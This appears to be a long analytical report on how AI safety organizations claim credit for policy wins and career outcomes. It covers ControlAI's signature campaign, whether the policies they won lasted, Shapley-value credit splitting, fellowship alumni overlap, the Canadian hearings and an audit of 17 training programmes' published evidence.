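ControlAI does well in the comparison, as the paper says. But the paper also concludes that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign, and its own figures show that Zero Hour had fewer parliamentary staff. Once staff are counted, the two are about level. The 3.5 years listed for The Big Ask run until its climate law passed, so it probably gathered signatures faster than the table suggests. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI signed up about 46 in sixteen months. The rest of ControlAI's total are members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures.

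Another comparison appears to contain an error. It gives ControlAI's reach as about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, against 6.8% of councillors for a pledge on Palestine. The 8.9% is 125 divided by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses at Westminster, but 32 of the 125 sit in the devolved legislatures. The other 93 are about 6.6% of Westminster's members, slightly below the figure for the Palestine pledge.

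At the 48.5% rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. ControlAI held more than 160, but unless it held many more, a large share of the 125 signatories signed by email or had already agreed before they met. The rate also leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation. Politicians who give up half an hour to hear about extinction risk are probably more open to the idea than those who don't, so the rate shows how well briefings work on willing listeners.

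The paper rates what ControlAI asks of politicians as a high level of commitment on a very new issue. It was unusual in 2024 for a legislator to sign a statement about extinction from AI. But the statement calls on the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation", and a backbencher can fairly comfortably ask a government to keep a promise.

lgonza and the co-author are open about their ties. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI commented on the draft, and the data on its campaign came from ControlAI itself. The authors published their work in parts to invite criticism, and the signatures are public enough for outsiders to check. The judgements are harder to check, including the ratings for novelty and commitment and the choice of which campaigns to compare.

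All eight comparators are well known and relatively successful. That makes the comparison of speed a demanding test, which works in the authors' favour. But the comparison is almost useless to a funder who wants to know how often a fast start leads to a law, because it leaves out campaigns that recruited quickly and then collapsed. Teles and Schmitt's point about the climate bill applies here, since most well-run campaigns fail.

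The comparison also can't show what would have happened without ControlAI. Nobody could have signed its statement if it hadn't written one, but funders care about whether Parliament regulates AI, and some of the signatories might have pushed for that anyway as the subject became more prominent. The amendment on emergency shutdowns that ControlAI helped to draft had not come before the House when the comparison was written. Zero Hour has about twice as many supporters in Parliament as ControlAI and is still campaigning for its bill after more than five years.

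Ministers have far more control over legislation than backbenchers do, and ControlAI had little access to them. The authors counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI. They present this as evidence of the odds against the campaign, which is fair, but it also makes the signatures look less likely to lead to legislation. Their conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction goes well beyond what a comparison of sign-up rates can support.

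### Whether the result lasted

An organization can prove that it influenced a policy, but the policy may not last. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. An organization that helped get the reporting requirement adopted could correctly claim credit for that, even though the requirement was no longer in force.

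Part of the order survives in California's SB 53. The order applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 uses the same phrase to define a frontier model. Wording that specific is "love to find" evidence that California's drafters borrowed it from the order, directly or by way of SB 1047. An organization that could show it had suggested the threshold to the White House would therefore have grounds to claim some credit for a state law that is still in force.

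Company policies can change even more easily. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR can still say it helped start the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which SB 53 now requires, but it can no longer cite the pause commitment at the first company that adopted one.

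SB 53 does little to prevent such changes. A large developer must follow its published framework, but can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic warned that without the law, companies might face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. Anthropic dropped its own pledge five months after Newsom signed the bill.

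Teles and Schmitt say that funders should at least consider whether a policy might be reversed, and whether the advocates have a plausible plan to defend it. Their example is the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which looked momentous when it passed but was gradually undone. Airline deregulation survived strong early opposition because it created forces that kept it in place.

Organizations have little reason to revisit old claims in their annual reports, because each report covers one year's achievements and the later reversal of a policy isn't one. IAPS narrowed its claims about the AI Action Plan during 2025, but the plan itself had not changed, and the narrower claims may only reflect a shorter document. Organizations can revise old claims, as 80,000 Hours did when it publicly cut its estimates of how many careers it had changed. For policy, it would be enough to list each past claim with its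 current status, such as in force, weakened or revoked.

SB 53's sponsors will soon have a good opportunity to do this, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions that decide which companies the law covers.

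## How credit is divided when several organizations took part

SB 53's three sponsors could all say they helped pass the law, and several think tanks have linked their work to the same passages of the AI Action Plan. Charity evaluators disagree about how funders should treat such overlapping claims.

### Credit that adds up to more than 100%

Effective altruists have argued for years about how to divide credit, mostly for donations, which are easier to count than laws. Critics of double counting give the example of a donor who hears about effective giving from one charity, signs the pledges of two others, and then gives $1,000 through a fourth. Each of the four may have spent $500 on the work that brought the donation in, so each can report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent. Together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. None of the four reports is dishonest, but none shows this loss.

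The critics compare this to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate teams each estimated the deaths from the disease they worked on. They say a staff member added up the estimates for the four biggest causes of death in one low-income country and got more deaths than the country had recorded from all causes.

Their opponents reply that credit can't be added up the way deaths can. Suppose a pledge organization recruits one donor, who gives $1 million and would have given nothing without it. If either the donor or the organization had not existed, charities would have received $1 million less, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. If neither had existed, the difference would still have been only $1 million. The separate figures compare what happened with two different imaginary worlds, so they need not add up to the difference from a third world in which neither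 exists. To add them, you would need a world in which the donor doesn't exist and also behaves as he would have without the organization.

On this view, Ruth's online course and summer fellowship could both truthfully claim credit for her, and a reader who counted two officials would be mistaken. The logic is sound, but it doesn't justify the four charities' spending. Even if each was indispensable, together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

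Counterfactual claims can also add up to less than the organizations achieved together. If Alder ran a campaign that Birch would otherwise have run with the same result, Alder's impact on that result is zero. But Alder's campaign freed Birch to do something else that year, and Alder could claim the value of that.

Defenders of current practice add that organizations often ask people about other influences, as 80,000 Hours did with its pledges, and that few pairs of organizations are indispensable to each other. If one disappeared, the other would usually find a decent use for its money. They conclude, without having measured it, that the claims of effective altruist groups probably don't add up to much more than 100%. Ajeya Cotra found an overstatement by a factor of two at 80,000 Hours, which suggests that asking people about other influences once doesn't remove the problem.

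### What to fund and whom to credit

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Donors want to know what the next grant would change, while readers of an annual report want to know who deserves credit for past results.

Suppose a research group can write a report for $6,000 and an outreach group can promote it for another $6,000. Together they would raise $10,000 for good causes, but neither would raise anything alone. If somebody has already paid for the research, a donor should give the outreach group $6,000, because that gift causes $10,000 in donations. If the research group will only start work once the outreach group has its money, raising the $10,000 takes $12,000 in total, and the donor should fund neither. A large funder that could pay for both should judge them as a single project.

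To reach all these answers, the donor only needs to know which decisions other people have already made and which depend on hers. She doesn't have to decide who deserves credit for the $10,000.

Credit for past work matters because funders use track records to decide which teams to trust, and a large funder needs to compare what its grantees achieved with what it spent on them. If it spent $12,000 on the two groups and each reported the full $10,000, the portfolio would appear to have made $8,000. If each reported half, the reports would correctly show a loss of $2,000. Avoiding this double counting is the main attraction of a rule whose shares add up to the actual result.

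### The Shapley value

The best-known rule of this kind is the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. The calculation has three steps:

1. List the people or organizations that took part, called the players, and estimate what every possible group of them would have achieved.
2. Put the players in every possible order. In each order, let them join one at a time, and record how much each adds on joining.
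3. Average each player's additions over all the orders.

As a formula, the share of player *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *n* is the number of players, *v*(*S*) is what the group *S* would have achieved, and the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. The second is what *i* adds to them.

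The table applies the rule to three results, each worth 100.

| What the result needed | Counterfactual impact | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 50 |
| Either A or B | A 0, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |
| A, plus either B or C | A 100, B 0, C 0 | A 66.7, B 16.7, C 16.7 |

When the result needs both organizations, whoever joins second adds the whole 100, and each organization is second in half of the orders. When either would do, whoever joins first adds the 100. When the result needs A and either B or C, there are six possible orders, and A adds the 100 in the four where it doesn't come first. B adds it in the order A, B, C, and C adds it in the order A, C, B.

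Alder and Birch are an example of the middle row. Neither gets credit for the incident-reporting rule under the counterfactual test, but the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere makes the same point about Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. In another example, closer to AI, ten people each release a copy of a dangerous model, and the first copy does all the damage. Each of the ten can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so on the counterfactual test nobody is responsible. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage.

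Sempere's case for the rule rests on four properties. The shares add up to the total. Players who contribute equally get equal shares. If a project consists of separate parts, a player's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts. A player who never adds anything gets nothing. An equal split among everyone present would satisfy the first three properties, so the last doesn't follow from them, though Sempere thinks it may. The last property is essential for impact claims because it denies credit to a group that merely signed a letter of support.

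The order in which players joined doesn't affect the Shapley value either. Sempere describes a donor who waits until someone else has paid half the cost of a project, then pays the rest and claims the whole result. A campaign group that joined a coalition a week before the vote could claim the whole result in the same way, but the Shapley value would give it no advantage over one that had joined at the start.

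He also argues that the rule would lead people to better choices. Twenty people can either join one project that needs all of them and is worth 100, or each run a small project worth 10. If each expects the other nineteen to join, each sees an impact of 100 from joining and 10 from working alone, so they all join and produce 100 in total. If they went by Shapley shares, each would get only 5 from the joint project, so they would work alone and produce 200.

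Sempere applies the rule to hiring too. If a job worth 100 has two equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, the organization that created the job gets 66.7 and each applicant gets 16.7, whichever of them it hires. In general, with *n* such applicants the organization's share is *n*/(*n* + 1), because it adds the full value in every order except those where it comes first. Sempere's figures for seven applicants, 85.71 for the organization and 2.38 for each applicant, are the shares for six. With seven, the organization would get 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8.

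### Where the shares mislead

The table also shows the rule's main weakness for a funder, which is that the shares don't indicate whether the result needed both organizations. A and B get 50 each even if either could have produced it alone. In that case the funder could cut A's grant, lose nothing and spend the money elsewhere, but if both were needed, the cut would lose the whole result.

In the example of the twenty people, the Shapley value leads to the wrong choice if nineteen of them have signed contracts with the joint project and can't leave. The last person would add 100 by joining and 10 by working alone, but the Shapley shares are still 5 and 10, which suggests working alone. Defenders of the Shapley value answer that the players should include only people whose decisions are still open. Sempere notes that with one such person, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact. But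 then a person's share depends on who had already committed, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

Sometimes neither measure gives the right answer. Suppose three research teams want to try different approaches to the same problem, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving it. A solution is worth 100 and each attempt costs 15. The first team funded adds 50 on average, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so a funder should pay for two. But if all three make an attempt, each team's Shapley share is about 29, almost twice its cost, which makes all three look worth funding. If each team instead calculated its counterfactual impact by assuming the other two were going ahead, it would expect to add 12.5 at a cost of 15. None would start, which is worse than funding all three. The teams could solve this by talking to one another, which is easier than agreeing on a formula. One advocate of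 Shapley values, challenged on cases like these, accepted that they were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund.

The shares also depend on whom the evaluator counts as a player, even when each organization's work is the same. If she counts only Alder and Birch, each gets 50. If she adds the ministry, which had to adopt the rule for it to take effect, their shares fall to 16.7 each. If she instead counts the ministry's four drafting officials separately, assuming that any of them could have blocked the rule, Alder and Birch get 3.3 each.

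Sempere acknowledges the difficulty with an example. A government spends $60 million vaccinating 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one player, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies that were all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. He points out that the charity is cheaper per vaccination than the government in both cases, so their ranking doesn't change. If a grantmaker were comparing two charities with closer figures, the ranking might change.

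Calculating a Shapley value also requires a great deal of information. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that the value could in principle measure contributions to a joint effort. It works in their simple case, where two farmers move a boulder that neither could lift alone, because everybody knows that the job takes exactly two people. They contrast this with campaigns against harmful customs such as footbinding in China, which lasted for about a thousand years and ended within a generation once enough families had given it up. Until a campaign reaches such a tipping point, each additional convert seems to achieve almost nothing, and nobody knows in advance where the point is. An evaluator therefore can't say what any smaller group of campaigners would have achieved.

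Most legislation raises the same difficulty. Voting rules fix how many votes a bill needs, but nobody knows how many lawmakers would have voted for it if a particular organization had not campaigned. A bill backed by fifty organizations has more than a quadrillion possible combinations of supporters, and the formula needs a value for each one. Statisticians can estimate the shares from a sample of combinations, but each value would still be a guess about a campaign that never took place.

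An organization that adopted Shapley shares on its own would also look worse than its competitors. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator that recommends it, a writer who popularizes the idea and a donor with $5,000. The donor's cost per life is $5,000 by the counterfactual measure but $20,000 by the Shapley value. Similarly, a fellowship that claimed a quarter of the credit for each graduate while its rivals claimed all of it for theirs would seem a quarter as effective. Few organizations will adopt Shapley shares voluntarily unless a funder asks all of them to report in the same way.

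### Fellows whom several programmes count

Credit for alumni is easier to divide than credit for laws, because an evaluator can often see from a public profile which programmes a person attended. One researcher went through the profiles of 647 alumni and current fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, Talos, IAPS, and the research fellowships run by ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London. Among them, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done another one before and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done both.

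If every programme claimed each of its alumni in full, their reports would together count these 647 people as about 800, nearly a quarter too many. The true excess is probably larger, because some of the 647 were still fellows and had not had time to do another programme, and the figures leave out the online courses and career advice that many people receive before a fellowship.

The 21.5% is a better guide to overlap among the nine programmes than their separate totals, which add up to 665, only 18 more than the number of people. The same data include 43 links between pairs of the nine, such as 13 between GovAI and ERA, so the researcher seems to have listed most people under a single programme.

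Programmes differ in where they come in a career. The table shows the five with the most profiles.

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

A simple way to avoid double counting is to give all the credit to the last programme a person attended before getting a job. Under that rule, MATS would lose credit for 15 of its 218 people and ERA for 17 of its 84. If the first programme got all the credit instead, MATS would lose credit for 33 and ERA for 8. Each rule favours some programmes over others, so a programme could choose whichever suited it.

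Splitting each person equally among their programmes avoids that choice. The result matches the Shapley value if the person needed all of the programmes, or if any one of them would have been enough. It is inaccurate when one programme mattered more than the others. Someone who did ERA and then MATS may have won her place at MATS because of her ERA project, or MATS might have admitted her anyway. Only the MATS selectors could say which, and her profile would list both programmes either way.

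A second fellowship also doesn't mean the first one failed. Three months of funding and mentoring are enough for some people to change careers, but others need six. Funders still have a reason to look at the overlap, because training someone in two programmes costs about twice as much, whoever gets the credit. A programme that reports its cost per employed alumnus leaves out what other programmes spent on the same person.

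A funder can avoid counting people twice by surveying individuals instead of programmes, because each person is counted once however many influences they had. Coefficient Giving did this in 2020 with a survey of people in effective altruism and related fields. The answers depend on how the funder phrases the question. If it asks people to divide 100 points among everything that influenced them, the points add up to 100 only because the form requires it. If it asks what percentage less they would have achieved without each influence, the answers can add up to 200 percent for someone who needed two programmes, and to zero for someone who would have managed with either. The second question is more useful for deciding what to fund and the first for dividing credit, so a funder would do well to ask both.

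### The Canadian hearings

ControlAI says its work "led to" hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Several organizations were involved, and the public record is good. Most of the witnesses ControlAI lists testified for a study of AI by the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics.

Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, proposed the study on 17 September 2025, and the committee agreed to it the same day, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2025). His motion asked for at least four meetings on the challenges of AI and how to regulate it, beginning with the minister responsible. Openparliament.ca's transcript, *Evidence of meeting #3 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, records his reasons. He quoted the May 2023 statement in which AI researchers and company leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should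 be a global priority, and he spoke repeatedly of a race to build superintelligence. He suggested Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal as a possible witness but did not mention ControlAI.

That silence is weak evidence, since MPs seldom name the groups that brief them. ControlAI had certainly begun work in Canada by then. By June 2026, it reported having briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, so its first briefings took place no later than about the end of August 2025. But it had probably not met many of them by mid-September, because in March 2026 it wrote that its combined total for Canada and Germany, with one employee in each country, had doubled from about 50 in the previous two months. Still, a single meeting with Thériault would have been enough.

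Others have as good a claim to have prompted Thériault. The Center for AI Safety published the statement he quoted, and Bengio had been warning about AI for years from a university in Thériault's province. Samuel Buteau, who leads ControlAI's work in Canada, used to work with Bengio at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, so ControlAI's influence and Bengio's may not be entirely separate. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the director of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the committee that his organization had been making recommendations to the federal government since 2022 (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). He did not claim credit for the study in his opening statement.

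The witnesses came from several of these organizations:

| Date | Witnesses from AI safety groups or research |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Malo Bourgon, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| 1 December 2025 | Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture |
| 26 January 2026 | Tessari L'Allié, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and the researcher Steven Adler |
| 2 February 2026 | Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, Université de Montréal |

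Neither MIRI nor the Future of Life Institute seems to have said publicly that it brought about the hearings. Testifying is weak evidence that an organization did so, because members of the public could also ask to appear.

Not all the organizations in the table are independent of each other. Alfour told MPs that he had helped to found ControlAI, according to the House of Commons of Canada's transcript, so an evaluator would have to decide whether to count Conjecture and ControlAI as one player or two. Suppose, for illustration, that the study needed Thériault and at least one of four prompts: the 2023 statement, Bengio's warnings, AI Governance and Safety Canada's lobbying and ControlAI's briefings. Thériault would get 80% of the credit and each prompt 5%. ControlAI's counterfactual impact would be zero, because any of the other three prompts would have been enough. If the evaluator counted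 Conjecture as a fifth prompt, it and ControlAI would get 3.3% each, or 6.7% between them, so an organization could increase its total share by splitting in two.

ControlAI's claim would be much stronger if Thériault had not considered a study until ControlAI briefed him. ControlAI and the MP would then each get 50% of the credit, and ControlAI's counterfactual impact would be 100%. "Led to" would be a fair description, even though the committee still had to agree.

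ControlAI may also have influenced what the hearings covered more than whether they took place. During the debate on the motion, other members asked about bias in algorithms, the use of AI to handle requests for government information, and online shops that set prices using customers' personal data. The chair wanted the study to keep to the committee's remit, which centres on privacy. Such a study might have barely touched on extinction. If ControlAI suggested some of the witnesses who warned about superintelligence, it could say it helped focus the hearings on that subject, although Thériault had raised it from the start.

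Thériault's staff could say when he first thought of the study and whom he had spoken to by then. The public lobbying registry may also show whether ControlAI met him before 17 September, because Canada requires registered lobbyists to file monthly reports of their arranged meetings with MPs.

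## How often published reports address these questions

ControlAI could ask Luc Thériault's office what prompted the Canadian hearings, and a fellowship could look up the applicants it narrowly rejected. Organizations seldom publish answers to such questions. In 2026 an evaluation specialist counted how many of 17 AI safety training programmes had published them. The specialist was new to the field, had no stake in any of the programmes and had never attended one.

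### The audit of 17 programmes

The list includes MATS, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact, Talos, Horizon, ERA, the Astra fellowship and Anthropic's fellowship. It also includes three mentored research schemes (SPAR, MARS and PIBBSS), the engineering course ARENA, AI Safety Camp, and Apart Research, which runs short research contests. The last three are the student programmes Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project, and Kairos, which brings newcomers into the field.

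The auditor's write-up gives no rule for choosing these 17. The list includes many of the best-known names but omits the fellowships at GovAI, IAPS and Pivotal. Kairos also runs some of the others on the list, including SPAR, so the 17 entries come from fewer than 17 organizations.

The auditor used AI to find and extract published results, then checked every figure against the live web page. This check catches figures the AI invented or misread but not reports it missed, so any remaining errors probably make the programmes look less open than they are.

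The table gives the counts. Its last column covers ML4Good, which published an impact assessment in response to the audit.

| What a programme might publish | How many of the 17 do | ML4Good |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 | No, but it aims to for its next cohort |
| The response rate for its survey | 2 | Yes |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 | Yes |
| Measures of success fixed before a cohort began | 0 | No, but it fixed them before surveying alumni |
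| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 | Yes |

The first row uses a broad definition of a comparison, which would have included a control group, a matched sample, random assignment or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Programmes that mention a counterfactual ask their own participants about it. The researcher who compiled the 647 alumni profiles publicly asked for an estimate of the share of fellows who would have entered AI safety anyway, and as far as the auditor could tell, nobody had tried to make one.

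None of the 17 programmes published a comparison, which is striking even for a small sample. If one in six programmes in a large field had published one, a random sample of 17 would include none only about 5% of the time. These 17 weren't chosen at random, but they are well known, and well-known programmes seem more likely than obscure ones to have run such a study.

The closest example the auditor found comes from the wider effective altruism movement. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed people who attended EAGx, a series of regional conferences, and used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in attendees' answers over time and subtracts the change among people who didn't attend. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The study did not compare accepted and rejected applicants, which EAGx's admissions process could have made possible.

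Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". This objection applies to a count of graduates but much less to a comparison with rejected applicants, who were also interested in the topic.

The response-rate row makes the programmes look slightly worse than they are, because it includes programmes that have never surveyed their alumni and so have no response rate to publish. It would be fairer to count only the programmes that ran a survey. If ten did, the share that published a response rate would be a fifth instead of about an eighth. MATS, one of the two that did, published its 46% response rate with the results of its 2024 survey. According to the auditor, every other programme with a survey published a percentage without saying how many people it came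 from.

A full cost per outcome is everything a programme spent, including salaries, divided by the number of results it claims. Without salaries, a programme with a large paid staff can look as cheap as one that relies on volunteers. AI Safety Camp is probably the only programme with a full cost per outcome, because an outside assessment gave a cost for each new researcher it produced.

The fourth row matters because a programme that defines success after learning where its alumni went can choose a definition that suits it, even without meaning to mislead anyone. MATS had sensible reasons for reducing its count of alumni in capabilities work, but if it had written down a counting rule before the survey, readers would not have to judge whether those reasons came before the decision to reduce the count.

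The auditor names MATS and ARENA as examples of programmes whose reports discuss their own limitations, so they may well be the two in the last row.

### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects, started in 2018 and is the oldest programme on the list, as far as the auditor could tell. It is also the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the estimate least favourable to the camp.

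*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* combines surveys with research into the careers of 101 participants from three camps. The assessors looked for involvement in safety research before and after the camp, then judged whether each participant who had become more involved would have succeeded without it.

Arb counted 5–10% of participants as researchers the field would not otherwise have gained, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. It compared this with producing researchers through Long-Term Future Fund grants to people who want to study AI safety. It also compared the value of a new researcher with the value of funding an existing project.

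Other programmes advertise placement rates of 70%, 80% or 90%, but Arb's test is much stricter than the measures behind those rates, which would fall if the programmes applied it. The rates might not fall to 10%, because selective, full-time, three-month fellowships may change more careers than the camp does.

Arb's figure depends on its judgement of what 101 people would have done without the camp, so the camp doesn't count as having a comparison group. Arb warned that some who did much more research afterwards might have done so anyway.

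### Do richer programmes publish less?

The auditor concluded that better-funded organizations appear to be less rigorous. AI Safety Camp spends between $60,000 and $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. BlueDot has raised $35 million but doesn't publish how it calculated its 25% placement rate or how many graduates the rate is based on. Kairos raised $50 million with what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

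MATS disagreed. It says it has more money than any other programme in the audit and tries to share a lot of data, and the auditor ranked it among the most transparent. MATS also believes that AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because the camp's fundraising had largely failed. If so, programmes publish evidence when they have to persuade strangers, and well-funded ones have less reason to do so. Richer programmes could then publish less without being more careless.

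The evidence can't show which explanation is right, because only a few programmes publish much, and the one that says it is the best funded is among them. Both explanations leave small donors and applicants worse off, because they have to rely on public evidence and most of the programmes that are doing well publish less of it.

In a retrospective on its grants for career programmes, Coefficient Giving wrote that it saw "a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes". It was considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards.

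### Where the boldest figures appear

The auditor also found that the highest figures tend to appear in less rigorous documents. LASR's 90% appears only in recruitment posts, and Talos's 70% only in an appeal for donations. Neither organization had published an impact report or a retrospective. The auditor contrasted them with programmes such as MATS and ARENA, whose reports give more modest figures and state their limitations.

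The sizes of the figures don't fit this pattern well. Talos's 70% is lower than the 78% in MATS's survey report, and Talos gives the numbers behind its percentage, which BlueDot doesn't. The difference is in what accompanies the figure, as MATS prints the response rate next to its 78%, while LASR gives applicants no response rate for its 90%.

The recruitment post doesn't explain its figure because it has to persuade busy people to apply, and nobody expects it to discuss survey methods. But one line would be enough to link to a page with the definition, the number of alumni and the date of the count. Until that page exists, the post is the only public source for the figure, and other people will repeat it as if it came from a study.

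Several organizations also gave one placement rate on a recruitment page and a different one in a list of accomplishments. The auditor, who did not name them, saw no malice in this because large organizations often update a figure in one place and forget to update it elsewhere.

### ML4Good's response

ML4Good wrote its impact assessment for a funding application and published it after the audit prompted it to. It then went through the auditor's criteria one by one, saying which it met. If its answers are right, adding it to the 17 would raise the counts to three out of 18 for a response rate, two for a full cost per outcome and three for caveats, while the two counts at zero would stay there.

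ML4Good also tried to extrapolate from the people who answered its survey to those who didn't. This requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer, but a stated assumption is more useful than a percentage that ignores them. ML4Good reduces non-response by asking participants, before the camp, to agree to complete surveys afterwards. The agreement is informal because a signed one would mean more work for the staff.

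ML4Good partly guarded against choosing favorable measures of success. It fixed them before surveying its alumni, so it couldn't pick the definition that gave the best percentage. But the camps were over by then, and staff may already have heard from alumni who had found jobs. A team with that knowledge could choose a measure on which it expects to do well. The auditor's stricter standard prevents this by requiring the measures to be fixed before the camp starts.

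A small fellowship elsewhere in the effective altruism movement addressed more of these questions in a single report. It gave its total cost as $229,726, including salaries, or about $11,000 per fellow. It used a control group and admitted that its assessment of the group "could be much more rigorous". It also listed its mistakes and reported that three fellows had difficult experiences with one of the organizers.

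That fellowship had the equivalent of about two full-time staff, so a small team can manage this kind of report. It claims one "counterfactual expected career contribution" for roughly every $10,000 it spent, or about one per fellow. Few programmes change the careers of nearly everyone they teach, so a donor would want to know how the fellowship defined a contribution.

### Policy institutes and campaign groups

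The audit's counts don't cover organizations whose main claims concern laws and policy documents. A reader can ask five similar questions of their annual reports: whether the organization says what would have happened without it, names other contributors, guards against double counting, cites outside evidence, and reports any failures.

IAPS's review of 2025 is a useful test because it claims some credit for the AI Action Plan and two bills within a few paragraphs.

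| Question | IAPS's review of 2025 | What decided the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened otherwise? | No | "Contributed to" allows for other causes but describes no alternative |
| Other contributors named? | No | "Helped advance" implies partners but doesn't name them |
| Guard against double counting? | No | Work on location verification supports claims about both the plan and a bill |
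| Evidence from outside? | Partly | It names two bills and several news outlets but quotes no official or legislator |
| Failures reported? | No | "Mixed delivery" refers to AI agents, not to the institute |

The fourth answer is the most debatable. The existence of the two bills doesn't show that their drafters used IAPS's research, though a lenient reader might accept the bills as outside evidence because anyone can look them up. The review also cites more than 40 media features, in outlets that include the *Economist* and the *New York Times*, and an appearance on *The Daily Show* by IAPS's chief strategy officer, Peter Wildeford. This coverage is good evidence that journalists found IAPS worth quoting, but weak evidence that it changed a policy. The answer would have been a clear yes if the review had quoted a congressional aide saying that a clause came from IAPS's work.

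A reader could also dispute the second answer. "Contributed to" is more modest than the wording many groups use, and it implies that IAPS did not write the plan alone. But a funder can't learn from it who else contributed. With a few more words, IAPS could have named the Institute for Progress, which had also asked for location checks on chips.

The fifth shows that IAPS can be candid about uncertainty. Its director writes that progress in AI agents fell short of what some had expected in 2025, and that new evidence sometimes contradicts the old. But the review doesn't mention any briefing that had no effect or any recommendation the government ignored. It is a short letter to supporters that ends by asking for donations, so it is more like Talos's appeal than MATS's survey report.

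The answers can depend on the document. ControlAI introduces its impact report with a four-sentence summary that says its work "led to" the Canadian hearings and mentions no other group. Based on that summary, the answer to the question about other contributors would be no. It might be "partly" based on ControlAI's longer account of the year, which names witnesses from other organizations.

GovAI's annual report for 2025 uses some methods that would suit impact claims, though it applies them to research. It summarizes a study by Luca Righetti of how AI might affect the risk of bioterrorism. He estimated that if AI enabled many more science graduates to carry out a biological attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the work. GovAI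 reports that their median estimates were similar to his and that all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

A policy institute could assess its own influence in the same way. It could estimate how much it changed a rule, show the estimate to several people who saw the drafting, and publish it with the range of their answers. That range might be narrower than the one for epidemics, because the drafters of a rule know far more about its origins than anyone knows about future epidemics.

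GovAI also lists the authors beneath each paper it highlights, including eight for a paper on technical infrastructure for AI agents. The list doesn't show what each person did, but it makes clear that the work was shared. A bill's sponsors are also public, but the people who suggested its clauses usually aren't, so an organization that wants to share credit for a law has to do so in its own report.

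One sentence can be enough to prevent double counting. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says that its course materials reach more than 550 students a year through AI safety groups, and explains that 250 of them come from ML4Good and more than 300 from another programme, AI Safety Collab. A funder of all three can therefore see that these are the same students and avoid counting them twice. The total is odd, because the 300 covers a single quarter of 2025 and the 250 a full year, but readers can see this only because CeSIA gave the breakdown.

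### What a missing answer means

The answers for IAPS are one reader's judgements about one short document, so they can't show how common these omissions are among policy groups. That would take at least a dozen reports and at least two people coding them separately. Choosing the reports would also be difficult because groups publish on different schedules. The menu on the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page links to impact reports for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025, so comparing each group's latest report would mean comparing different years.

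Yes-or-no answers also hide large differences. In the audit, BlueDot and Talos both get a no for having a comparison group and for publishing a response rate, but Talos says how many alumni it counted and BlueDot doesn't. A programme that makes no claim about its alumni gets the same answers, even though it has misled nobody.

The most important limit is that the audit and the five questions cover only public documents. ML4Good's assessment existed before the audit, but anyone searching the web would have concluded that it didn't. MATS says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never published the investigations. Other funders may hold similar files on other grantees.

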